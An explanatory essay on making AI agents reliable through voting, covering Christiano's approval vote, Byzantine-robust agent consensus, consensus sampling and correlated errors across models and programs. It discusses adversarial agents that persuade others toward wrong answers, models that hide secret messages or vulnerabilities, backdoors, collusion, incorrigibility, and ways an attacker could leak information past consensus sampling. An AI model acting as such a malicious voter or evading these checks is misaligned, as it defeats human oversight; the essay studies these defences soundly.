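At one extreme in Liu's data, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, ran at a temperature of 0.2 on 8,192 examples that asked whether a sentence answers a given question. Two sampled answers were both wrong on 1,272 examples, and exactly one was right on 51. When the first answer was wrong, the second was also wrong about 98% of the time. A majority vote of three can change average accuracy by at most half the share of examples where exactly one of two answers is right, or about 0.3 percentage points here. Allowing for sampling error, Liu puts the highest plausible gain at 0.46 points.

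Two other small models passed the test at a temperature of 2, where the random draw matters much more. Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions were duplicates. It gave 2,310 split pairs of answers and 966 doubly wrong pairs, just enough to pass. These counts imply a gain of at least 0.70 points at the 95% confidence level, and a third run on 1,024 of the examples gave an actual gain of 3.22 points.

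The other model, Phi-4-mini, also received a randomly chosen wording of the question on each run. Three votes raised its accuracy by 4.65 points to 81.15%, but a single run with one plain, fixed wording reached 84.28% on the same examples. Voting therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the extra randomness. This is a good reason to compare a voting system with the best single run available, not only with its own single runs.

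Larger models also repeat many of their mistakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In one part of the study, four models each answered one question about each of 93 contracts twelve times. The contract and question stayed the same, but the request came in four versions that differed in which other statements the model could see and which answers it had to return. Each vote combined three answers from different versions.

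| Model | Questions with the same wrong answer all twelve times | Share of all errors from those questions | Change in accuracy with three votes (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev-1.13.0 | 17 of 93 | 74% | −1.02 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 11 of 93 | 61% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 8 of 93 | 43% | −0.65 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 6 of 93 | 42% | −0.63 |

None of the changes is distinguishable from zero. Voting didn't help Terra or Sonnet, even though more than half of each model's errors were not fully persistent. A vote can correct an occasional wrong answer on a question that a model usually gets right, but it can also overrule an occasional right answer on a question that the model usually gets wrong, and here the two effects roughly cancelled. When all twelve of Sonnet's answers agreed, they were still wrong 8% of the time. For Jev, a system that chooses between fixed options,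 the figure was 20%.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) most directly illustrates the one-half threshold. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, tests language models as judges. The judge reads another model's work, such as a research report or the full record of a coding session, and decides whether it meets one stated requirement. The researchers compare this decision with a human label. In the voting experiment, they ran each judge nine times per item on about a fifth of the benchmark.

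On the coding sessions, they split the results of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, according to whether a single run was usually right. It was usually wrong on 19.8% of the items. On those items, accuracy fell as the number of votes rose:

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on items that a single run usually got wrong | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

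The final zero follows from how the researchers sorted the items. They used the same nine runs that supplied the votes and put an item in this group only if most of its runs were wrong, so a majority vote over all nine had to be wrong. Much of the earlier decline also follows from this sorting.

Some items could have landed in the group through bad luck, but items that the judge gets right half the time would then have shown an accuracy of about 36%. The starting accuracy of 10.5% is so much lower that most of these items must be ones that GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gets wrong. A few may have questionable labels, since two independent groups of annotators initially disagreed on almost 10% of the benchmark.

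GPT-OSS-120B's overall score on the coding sessions was 0.6 points higher with three votes than with a single run, but 3.6 points lower with nine. A mixture of inputs would produce this rise and fall. However, the other five judges that Peng and colleagues tested all scored 0.6 to 4.0 points higher with nine votes than with one. The score gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, and unmet requirements are scarce in the coding data, so a handful of items could account for much of the fall.

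The same thing can happen on a single hard problem. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and took votes among up to 30 solutions. Accuracy improved with more votes on two of them. On problem 3, where the right answer is 4, the model answered 2 more often, and accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added votes. They ran only five trials per problem, so the exact curve is unreliable, but they proved that accuracy tends to zero as the number of votes grows if any one wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

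Nobody designed the contracts, coding sessions or olympiad problems to mislead a model, yet a large share of the errors were persistent.

### Why would a failure not depend on the input?

Christiano's proposal assumes that an agent has a small chance of failing on any given input. The first commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post questions this assumption, pointing out that if the agent is very likely to fail on some questions, voting makes failure on those questions even more likely. The commenter recognises that Christiano had set this problem aside under the name of security amplification, but finds the remaining problem puzzling.

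The commenter thinks reliability amplification is meant to make an agent less likely to become incorrigible, that is, to stop accepting correction from the people it works for. The commenter expects that something in the input would make the agent incorrigible. If the agent only ever sees inputs too small to corrupt it, then it should never become incorrigible, and it is unclear what failure probability would be left for voting to remove.

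Part of the answer is that voting requires much less than the objection implies. The chance of failure can vary widely with the input, provided that it stays below one half on every input. The random draws only have to be independent once the input is fixed. For example, if an input raised the chance of failure from 0.01% to 5%, five votes would bring it back down to about 0.1%. Voting can therefore help even when inputs can corrupt the agent, as long as no input is likely to. Keeping inputs small might make corruption unlikely on every input, even if it remains possible.

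Random sampling can also cause failures without any special input. The usual formula for turning a language model's internal scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, although some programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Training can make a bad reply very improbable, but a small chance of it normally remains on every input, and one unlucky draw can change the rest of the reply. MAKER's results on the Towers of Hanoi are consistent with this, since errors occurred on about one step in a thousand and almost never repeated. But those were errors in moving disks, so they are weak evidence that an agent's willingness to accept correction could lapse in the same way.

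Training itself could also go wrong by chance, which would fit the commenter's description of a failure that is all-or-nothing and unrelated to any particular input. Every run of the resulting model would share the fault, so voting among those runs would not remove it. Christiano's mathematics would still apply if each voter were trained separately and the training processes went wrong independently, but this would be much more expensive than running one model several times.

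The commenter also asks whether reliability amplification would still be needed if researchers could train agents to behave well even on the worst possible input. It wouldn't be if such training worked perfectly. Suppose instead that training could guarantee only that the agent fails at most 10% of the time on any input. The agent would be far too unreliable for dangerous work, but a majority vote over 23 independent runs would fail less than once in a million times on every input.

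The best case for reliability amplification seems to be that voting can remove most of the remaining failures with little computation. This requires something else to have first pushed p(x) well below one half on every input, including inputs chosen to cause a failure. The objection to relying on voting alone remains strong, because voting does not bring p(x) below one half.

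## How can agents vote when there is no single right answer, or when one of them is malicious?

Agents can vote on questions with many acceptable answers if they can recognise a good proposal that they would not have made themselves. A malicious agent then does limited harm, provided the others outnumber it and it is no more persuasive than they are. Consensus sampling is a separate method that compares the probabilities several models assign to the same output. It needs no judgement from the agents, but it often returns nothing.

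### When the answers are scattered

The one-half threshold assumes that all failed runs give the same answer. When many answers are possible, a plurality vote returns the most common one, even if it has far less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer 20% of the time and spreads the other 80% evenly over 80 acceptable answers. The harmful answer is 20 times as common as any other, so the group nearly always picks it, even though a single run behaves well four times in five. Conversely, if one good answer has 20% of the probability and the errors are all different, the group nearly always succeeds even though a single run usually fails.

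Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove a bound on how quickly the most common answer takes over. Let M be the number of possible answers and γ the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. With K independent votes, the most common answer wins with probability at least

1 − (M − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2)

In the example, M is 81 and γ is 0.19, so 498 votes guarantee that the harmful answer wins 99% of the time. The bound is loose, and about 50 votes are enough in this case.

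The most common answer can depend on how the program makes its random draws. In an example from Dufour and colleagues, an answer consists of two choices between A and B, and the model slightly prefers the right ones, A first and then B. If the program makes a new draw for each choice, AB comes up 36% of the time, more often than any other answer. If it uses one draw for both choices in a way that pushes them toward the same letter, AB comes up only 20% of the time, while AA and BB come up 40% each. The vote then returns a wrong answer, although the model's preferences haven't changed.

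Counting votes also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers or moves in a puzzle. But two essays or two programs will almost never match word for word, so each would get only one vote.

Christiano gave an example to show that reliability amplification needs some help from the agents. In it, an agent picks at random among 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If the copies with good answers have no way to agree with each other, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%. Redundant circuits avoid this problem because all the working copies produce the same result.

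### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano's solution was to let the agents judge each other's proposals:

1. Draw three agents independently from the distribution A.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes, then pick at random among those with the most approvals.

If all three agents are aligned, the group takes an aligned action. If two or three are adversarial, the group fails, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. A single adversary appears in about 3ε of groups. If these groups picked one of the three proposals at random, they would pick the adversary's a third of the time, and the total failure rate would be about ε, no better than a single agent's. The scheme therefore helps only if aligned agents can recognise good proposals, or each other, better than chance.

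Suppose there are two good proposals and one from an adversary. Two aligned agents always approve both good proposals, and the adversary approves only its own. The result then depends on how many aligned agents the adversary can persuade to approve its proposal too.

| Aligned agents fooled | Approvals for each good proposal | Approvals for the bad proposal | Chance that the bad proposal wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
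| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the adversary fools each aligned agent independently with probability f, its proposal wins with probability (2f + f²)/3. For small ε, the group beats a single agent when this is less than one third, which requires f to be below about 41%. With f at 10%, the group cuts a failure rate of 1% to 0.24%. Three such groups could then vote in the same way and cut the rate to about 0.05%, if an adversarial group is no more persuasive than an adversarial agent. Christiano hoped that repeating this process could turn even a small advantage over chance into a large one.

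But two copies of the same model may well fall for the same argument. If the adversary always fools both or neither, the bad proposal wins with probability f, and the first group's failure rate is 0.32% instead of 0.24%.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives similar conditions for getting better reasoning out of a fixed model. Some of the model's proposed moves must be useful, something must distinguish them from the rest, and the moves must add up to steady progress.

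The agents' abilities also have to be roughly balanced. Christiano's extreme case is a discussion between two friendly humans and a malicious superintelligence, which would probably get its way. Even if the humans always reject its proposal, it can decide which of theirs wins by approving one of them. An adversary no smarter than the others gains little from this, because they can favour the better proposal themselves, but a much smarter one can choose a proposal with a flaw that the others can't see. About 3ε of the groups contain an adversary, so if it always got its way, groups would fail about three times as often as a single agent.

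### Actions that belong to one plan

The scheme so far covers a single decision. A series of decisions is harder, because a good action often makes sense only as part of a plan. Suppose three agents are writing a program, and each privately works out a different design and proposes its first step. Only the agent whose step wins has the design behind it, so the other two can't take over if that agent later fails.

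Christiano therefore needed a stronger assumption: for any private plan a single agent could form, the group can develop a shared plan that serves the same purpose, so that the others can continue if one member fails. It would also be enough for pairs of agents to share a plan, if the third could arbitrate between them when one failed. This difficulty did not arise for MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, because every prompt contained the strategy and the positions of all the disks.

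Language models are not yet good at reaching agreement, even when any valid answer would do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents exchange messages in rounds to try to agree on a number. No agent preferred one number to another. Even without malicious agents, the groups did not reliably agree, and larger groups did worse. Adding a few malicious agents reduced success further. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, which are less dangerous than agreement on a value corrupted by a malicious agent.

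These models may have struggled partly because they had to manage the agreement themselves. In the classical theory of agreement among machines, a Byzantine member is one that may do anything, including sending different messages to different members. A procedure for reaching agreement exists if a group with B Byzantine members has at least 3B + 1 members. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), prompted language models failed to agree even in groups of this size. Classical filters, which discard extreme values before an agent updates its own, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. This is encouraging for agreement on numbers, but there is no obvious way to discard the extremes and average the rest when the values are designs for a program.

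### When reliability and capability can both grow

Each redundant circuit still does its whole job, but agents lose some capability by spending time on each other's proposals. Christiano did not know whether anything could offset this loss.

Reliability amplification can at best reduce the failure rate from ε to order ε², and only if two aligned agents reach the right consensus every time. In that case, alternating it with capability amplification is almost certain to work for an agent that starts out reliable enough. Some fixed number of rounds of capability amplification makes up for the capability lost in one round of reliability amplification. Those rounds multiply the failure rate by a constant, but if ε is small enough, squaring it lowers the failure rate by more than they raise it.

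Christiano thought a smaller gain more likely, because aligned agents will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal. The rate then falls only by a constant factor. In the small model with f at 10%, this factor is at most about 4.8, however reliable the agents are. For this case, he gave the condition

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

One round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and reduces capability by Δ. One round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and increases capability by Δ′.

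The logarithms appear because the factors multiply from round to round. Undoing the loss of reliability from one round of capability amplification takes log R′ / log R rounds of reliability amplification. Those rounds reduce capability by Δ · log R′ / log R, so the capability gained, Δ′, must be larger than that. If R′ is 10 and R is 4.8, a round of capability amplification must add more than about 1.5 times as much capability as a round of reliability amplification removes.

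Christiano gave no figures for Δ or Δ′, and it is not obvious how to measure them. He also expected the human overseer and the training method to limit how reliable the agents could become. He did add the approval vote to the public code for his training scheme, where he moved the problem from a list of things that "will fail" to a list of things that needed improvement.

### A malicious member in a secret vote

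For a question with one right answer, a secret vote limits a malicious member's influence to a single vote, but that can still be too much in a small group. Suppose honest runs fail 1% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and one of three voters is malicious and always votes for that answer. The group then fails whenever either honest voter does, about 2% of the time, which is worse than trusting one honest run. With five voters, one of them malicious, the group fails only if at least two of the four honest voters do, which happens about 0.06% of the time.

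In a discussion, the malicious member can also change how the others vote. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of three language models, one of which was told to argue for a given wrong answer. The agents answered multiple-choice questions separately, read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, and then took a majority vote. The researchers ran the evaluation five times on a sample of 100 questions from each set. The table gives the change in the group's accuracy from the first round to the last, in percentage points.

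| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Medicine (MedMCQA) | Law (SCALR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | +2.6 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 | −25.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 | −12.2 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 | −9.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −8.6 | −16.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

The adversary had one vote in both rounds, so these losses come from what it said, not from its vote. Four of the five models would have done better by voting immediately. Adding agents or rounds made little difference.

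GPT-4o resisted best, and its agreement with the adversary fell during the discussion. But its resistance depended on how good the arguments were. When the adversary wrote several arguments and sent only the one a separate model ranked most convincing, GPT-4o went from gaining 2.6 points on TruthfulQA to losing 5. These models are all old now, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But newer adversaries are presumably more persuasive too, so it isn't clear which side has gained.

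How a group is organised also affects how well it copes with faulty agents. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), researchers inserted mistakes into some agents' work on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others who could talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements, for which the examples were a chain and a group of equals. Letting agents challenge what they received, and adding an inspector to review and correct messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors, although the inspector could also be faulty.

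### Is discussion worth the risk?

Discussion often fails to help even when every agent is honest. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), majority voting without discussion accounted for most of the gains attributed to debate. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the same model scored 66.7% on hard general-knowledge questions when each agent reviewed only its own work, and 60.7% when the agents debated. Llama-3.1-8B also scored slightly lower with debate on hard arithmetic problems, though that difference could be due to chance.

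The likely reason is that agents give too much weight to agreement. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models often abandoned right answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports how often agents in a majority change their answers when they discuss logic problems. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, gemini-2.5-flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time and gpt-5-mini 30.0%, but the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite managed only 3.6% in one mix of models. So discussion can repair a failure that most runs share, which a vote can't do, but it doesn't do so reliably.

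None of this refutes Christiano's scheme, which has agents judge proposals instead of converging on one. Still, the agents talk before proposing anything, so an early mistake or a persuasive adversary could affect all three proposals. Having each agent draft a solution before seeing the others' would reduce this risk. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) recommends this because it makes the answers more varied. It also recommends voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge questions, so the case against discussion depends on the task.

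Scoring is another way to choose between answers that don't match. In some systems, one agent, the leader, proposes an answer and the others vote on whether to accept it. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), several malicious leaders in a row can delay such a system, and the voters may accept a mediocre answer when another agent has a better one. The paper describes an alternative in which evaluators score all the answers and the system combines their scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A minority of dishonest evaluators can't move this point arbitrarily far, although they could do so with an ordinary average.

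Weighting votes by the agents' stated confidence is riskier, since a malicious agent can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) instead has the receiving agent estimate how much confidence to place in each message. All these methods depend on honest evaluators being able to tell good answers from bad ones, an ability Christiano's scheme also needs.

### Consensus sampling

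Some harmful outputs look exactly like good ones. A program may contain a vulnerability that no reviewer can find, and a picture may hide a secret message (steganography). *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore uses probabilities instead of inspecting content. Unlike humans, many AI models can calculate how likely they were to produce a particular output. For a language model, this is the product of the token probabilities. If one model gives an output a far higher probability than the others do, there is reason to suspect it.

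The method takes k models, a number s of them assumed to be safe, and a limit of R rounds. Nobody has to know which models are the safe ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Ask all k models how probable that output was.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k figures.

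If the program accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. Here is how step 3 treats two outputs when k is 3 and s is 2:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Malicious model | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound program | 30% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 75% |
| Program with a hidden flaw | 0.01% | 0.03% | 30% | 0.02% | 10.01% | 0.2% |

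Choosing a model at random and using its output would return the flawed program 10% of the time. Consensus sampling has a 0.02% chance of returning it in each round, so at most a 0.2% chance over ten rounds.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the chance of returning a particular output is the chance of drawing it multiplied by the chance of accepting it. The chance of drawing it is the average of the k models' probabilities for it, which cancels the denominator in step 3 and leaves the average of the s lowest. This can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all the unsafe outputs shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models, so the risk over R rounds is at most R times that.

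This bound holds for each prompt separately, whatever the malicious models do. It also holds for every possible definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one. But it is useful only if the safe models' risk is tiny. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) gave the example of a model that users can trick into misbehaving 5% of the time, for which a factor of ten makes the guarantee nearly worthless. An aligned model should almost never plant a vulnerability or a secret message, so the risk would still be very small after a tenfold increase.

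Consensus sampling does not reduce the random failures that ordinary voting removes. If all k models are identical, the two averages in step 3 are equal, so the program always accepts the first output and fails as often as a single run. This also applies to Christiano's agent with 99 good answers and one bad one. The method is better suited to faults in training. If three separately trained models each had an independent chance ε of being malicious, two or more would be malicious only about 3ε² of the time. If at most one were malicious, the bound would still limit the risk. This estimate assumes that separately trained models fail independently, which may not be true.

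### Abstention and overlap

How often the program abstains depends on how much the models' outputs overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities, which equals one minus their total variation distance. If two of the three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the program has at least a 10% chance of accepting an output in each round. Over R rounds, it therefore abstains at most 0.9ᴿ of the time, which is 35% for ten rounds and just under 1% for 44. More rounds also weaken the safety bound, which for 44 rounds is 44 times the safe models' average risk.

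A malicious model can make the program abstain more often by giving low probabilities to good answers. The limit on abstention therefore requires most of the models to be safe, while the safety bound does not.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open-weight model. For each of 30 prompts, two sources drew ordinary images and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its images. The third source's 150 images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all of them. Choosing a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

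The researchers say this was an easy test. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The malicious source gave its own image a probability of one and every other image a probability of zero, so it was very easy to catch. The program should accept an ordinary image in about half of all rounds, so the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results fit these predictions reasonably well for 30 prompts.

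A subtler attacker could spread a message over many outputs, each plausible to the safe models. With this method, control over the malicious models can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information to a response. When R is 4, that is about 2.3 bits, far fewer than the 67 needed for the card number. Repeated requests could still leak the number a little at a time.

Low overlap is the main obstacle to using consensus sampling for ordinary text. Two safe models may word the same answer differently, and small differences can compound with each token, so the overlap may shrink exponentially with length. Short answers in a fixed format are more promising. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having powerful models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the output. The small model provides a common standard for the others to stay close to, but it also limits the quality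 of the result.

The method also needs s models that are safe on the given prompt. It could work well against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular prompt triggers, if an attacker has planted it in only a minority of the models. It is less promising against prompts that make many models misbehave.

### Doing without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an output. If all R rounds fail, the program goes back to the rejected outputs and keeps up to s of those with the highest chances of acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the output with the largest total. This is meant to rescue good outputs to which malicious models gave very low probabilities. But it also favours outputs that only a few models rate very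 highly, so a malicious model can exploit it by giving its own outputs very high probabilities.

The safety bound has an extra term, the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the program then picks something unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. However, the chance that all R rounds fail equals the original method's abstention rate, which was 72% to 83% in the paper's experiments.

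The researchers built the safe models' probabilities from three real models and simulated the malicious ones by altering those probabilities. Their "safe rate" is the share of all attempts that return an output from a safe model, so abstentions lower the original method's safe rate. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstentions from 100% gives the share of outputs from malicious models.

| Malicious models | Method | Output from a safe model | Output from a malicious model | Abstained |
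| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A minority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half | Original | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half | Reliable | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Colluding | Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new method returned far more outputs from safe models, but also more from malicious ones in every setting, and about twice as many under collusion. The original also did badly under collusion, since most of the few outputs it returned came from malicious models. These figures show which kind of model produced an output, not whether the output was harmful, and a malicious model's output may be harmless if the safe models also find it likely. The new method may be the better choice for a chatbot that answers everyday questions, but for code that will run without review, returning nothing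 72% of the time could be preferable to accepting a malicious model's program 17% of the time.

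## Does it help to use different models?

Voting usually helps more across different models than across repeated runs of one model, if the models are about equally good. But it helps much less than it would if the models failed independently.

Voting across different models helps more when their failures overlap less. Copies of one model are weak on the same inputs, but a second model may be right where the first nearly always fails. Suppose three models each always fail on a different 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Rerunning any one of them leaves its failure rate at 1%, while a majority vote among the three never fails. If all three fail on the same 1% of inputs, the vote fails on that 1% too.

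### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers studied this overlap long before language models existed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that programs fail because of design mistakes, rather than wearing out as circuits do, and that identical copies repeat those mistakes. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several programmers or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a vote. Writing everything several times is expensive, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

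The case for the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

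The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as you would expect from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

By the published counts, a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 37 times in a million, if the vote fails whenever at least two of the three programs do. The average single program failed 19 times as often. If the programs had failed independently, though, the vote would have failed only about once in a million. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same test, so a vote among all 27 would have made no errors.

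Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

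Programmers with different backgrounds still made some of the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes first, leaving the common ones.

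The experiment covered a single small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it fails. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two complained that their work had been described inaccurately and said they had tested one hypothesis, that versions fail independently.

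### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, why we should expect such programs to fail together. Of all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. θ(x) corresponds to p(x), with the choice of programmer replacing the random draw.

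Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

m² + Var(θ)

where m is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ(x) across inputs. Independence would give m² alone. As with repeated runs of a model, the variance is above zero unless every input is equally hard. Separately written programs will therefore usually fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never communicate. (A particular pair can still do better than average, for example if its two programs happen to fail on different inputs.)

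Even modest differences in difficulty between inputs matter when the reliability target is high. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes a vote among seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough if their failures were independent.

Adding versions, like adding runs, can help at first and then do harm. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions were better than fewer or more.

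### Choosing different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x). The chance that a program from each method fails on the same input is

m_A · m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Using different methods replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

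Suppose programs written by method A fail 2% of the time on half of the inputs and never on the rest, while programs written by method B fail 2% of the time on the other half and never on the first. Every program fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two programs from method A fail together on 0.02% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. A program from method A and a program from method B never fail together.

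This is the best theoretical argument for diversity, but it requires methods with different weak points. Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to allocate methods for certain systems that succeed if any one version does. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can check in practice.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that it is also impractical to show by testing that very reliable systems fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in 100 million. It would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is that low.

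Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in the systems that used diverse software. They thought diversity had probably contributed to this record, but had too little data to say how much.

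### Language models make many of the same mistakes

Different language models are probably less independent than the 27 programs were, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

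Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Shared mistakes hurt plurality voting, which works best when the wrong answers are scattered.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They compared the probability that two models pick the same option with the probability for independent models of the same accuracy. A score of zero means no more agreement than independent models would show, and a score of one means complete agreement. The scores rose as models became more capable.

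One likely reason, which Knight and Leveson suggested for software, is that improving a model removes the mistakes that are easiest to find and fix. The mistakes that remain are more likely to be on questions that are hard for every model. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Mistakes in the answer keys may also explain some of the trend. If a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

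Shared mistakes also affect groups in which models judge each other's proposals, as in Christiano's approval vote, because a judge is less likely to notice a mistake it shares. Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored ten percentage points higher than the smaller Qwen on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

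### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose there are k judges. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let σ² be the variance of this score. Let φ be the correlation between any two judges' scores, assumed to be the same for every pair. The share of wrong votes is the average of the k scores. Its variance is made up of k individual variances and k(k − 1) covariances of φσ² each, all divided by k²:

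(kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

All k votes count in full if φ is 0, and they amount to a single vote if φ is 1. For values in between, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ as k grows, so adding judges can never raise it above that.

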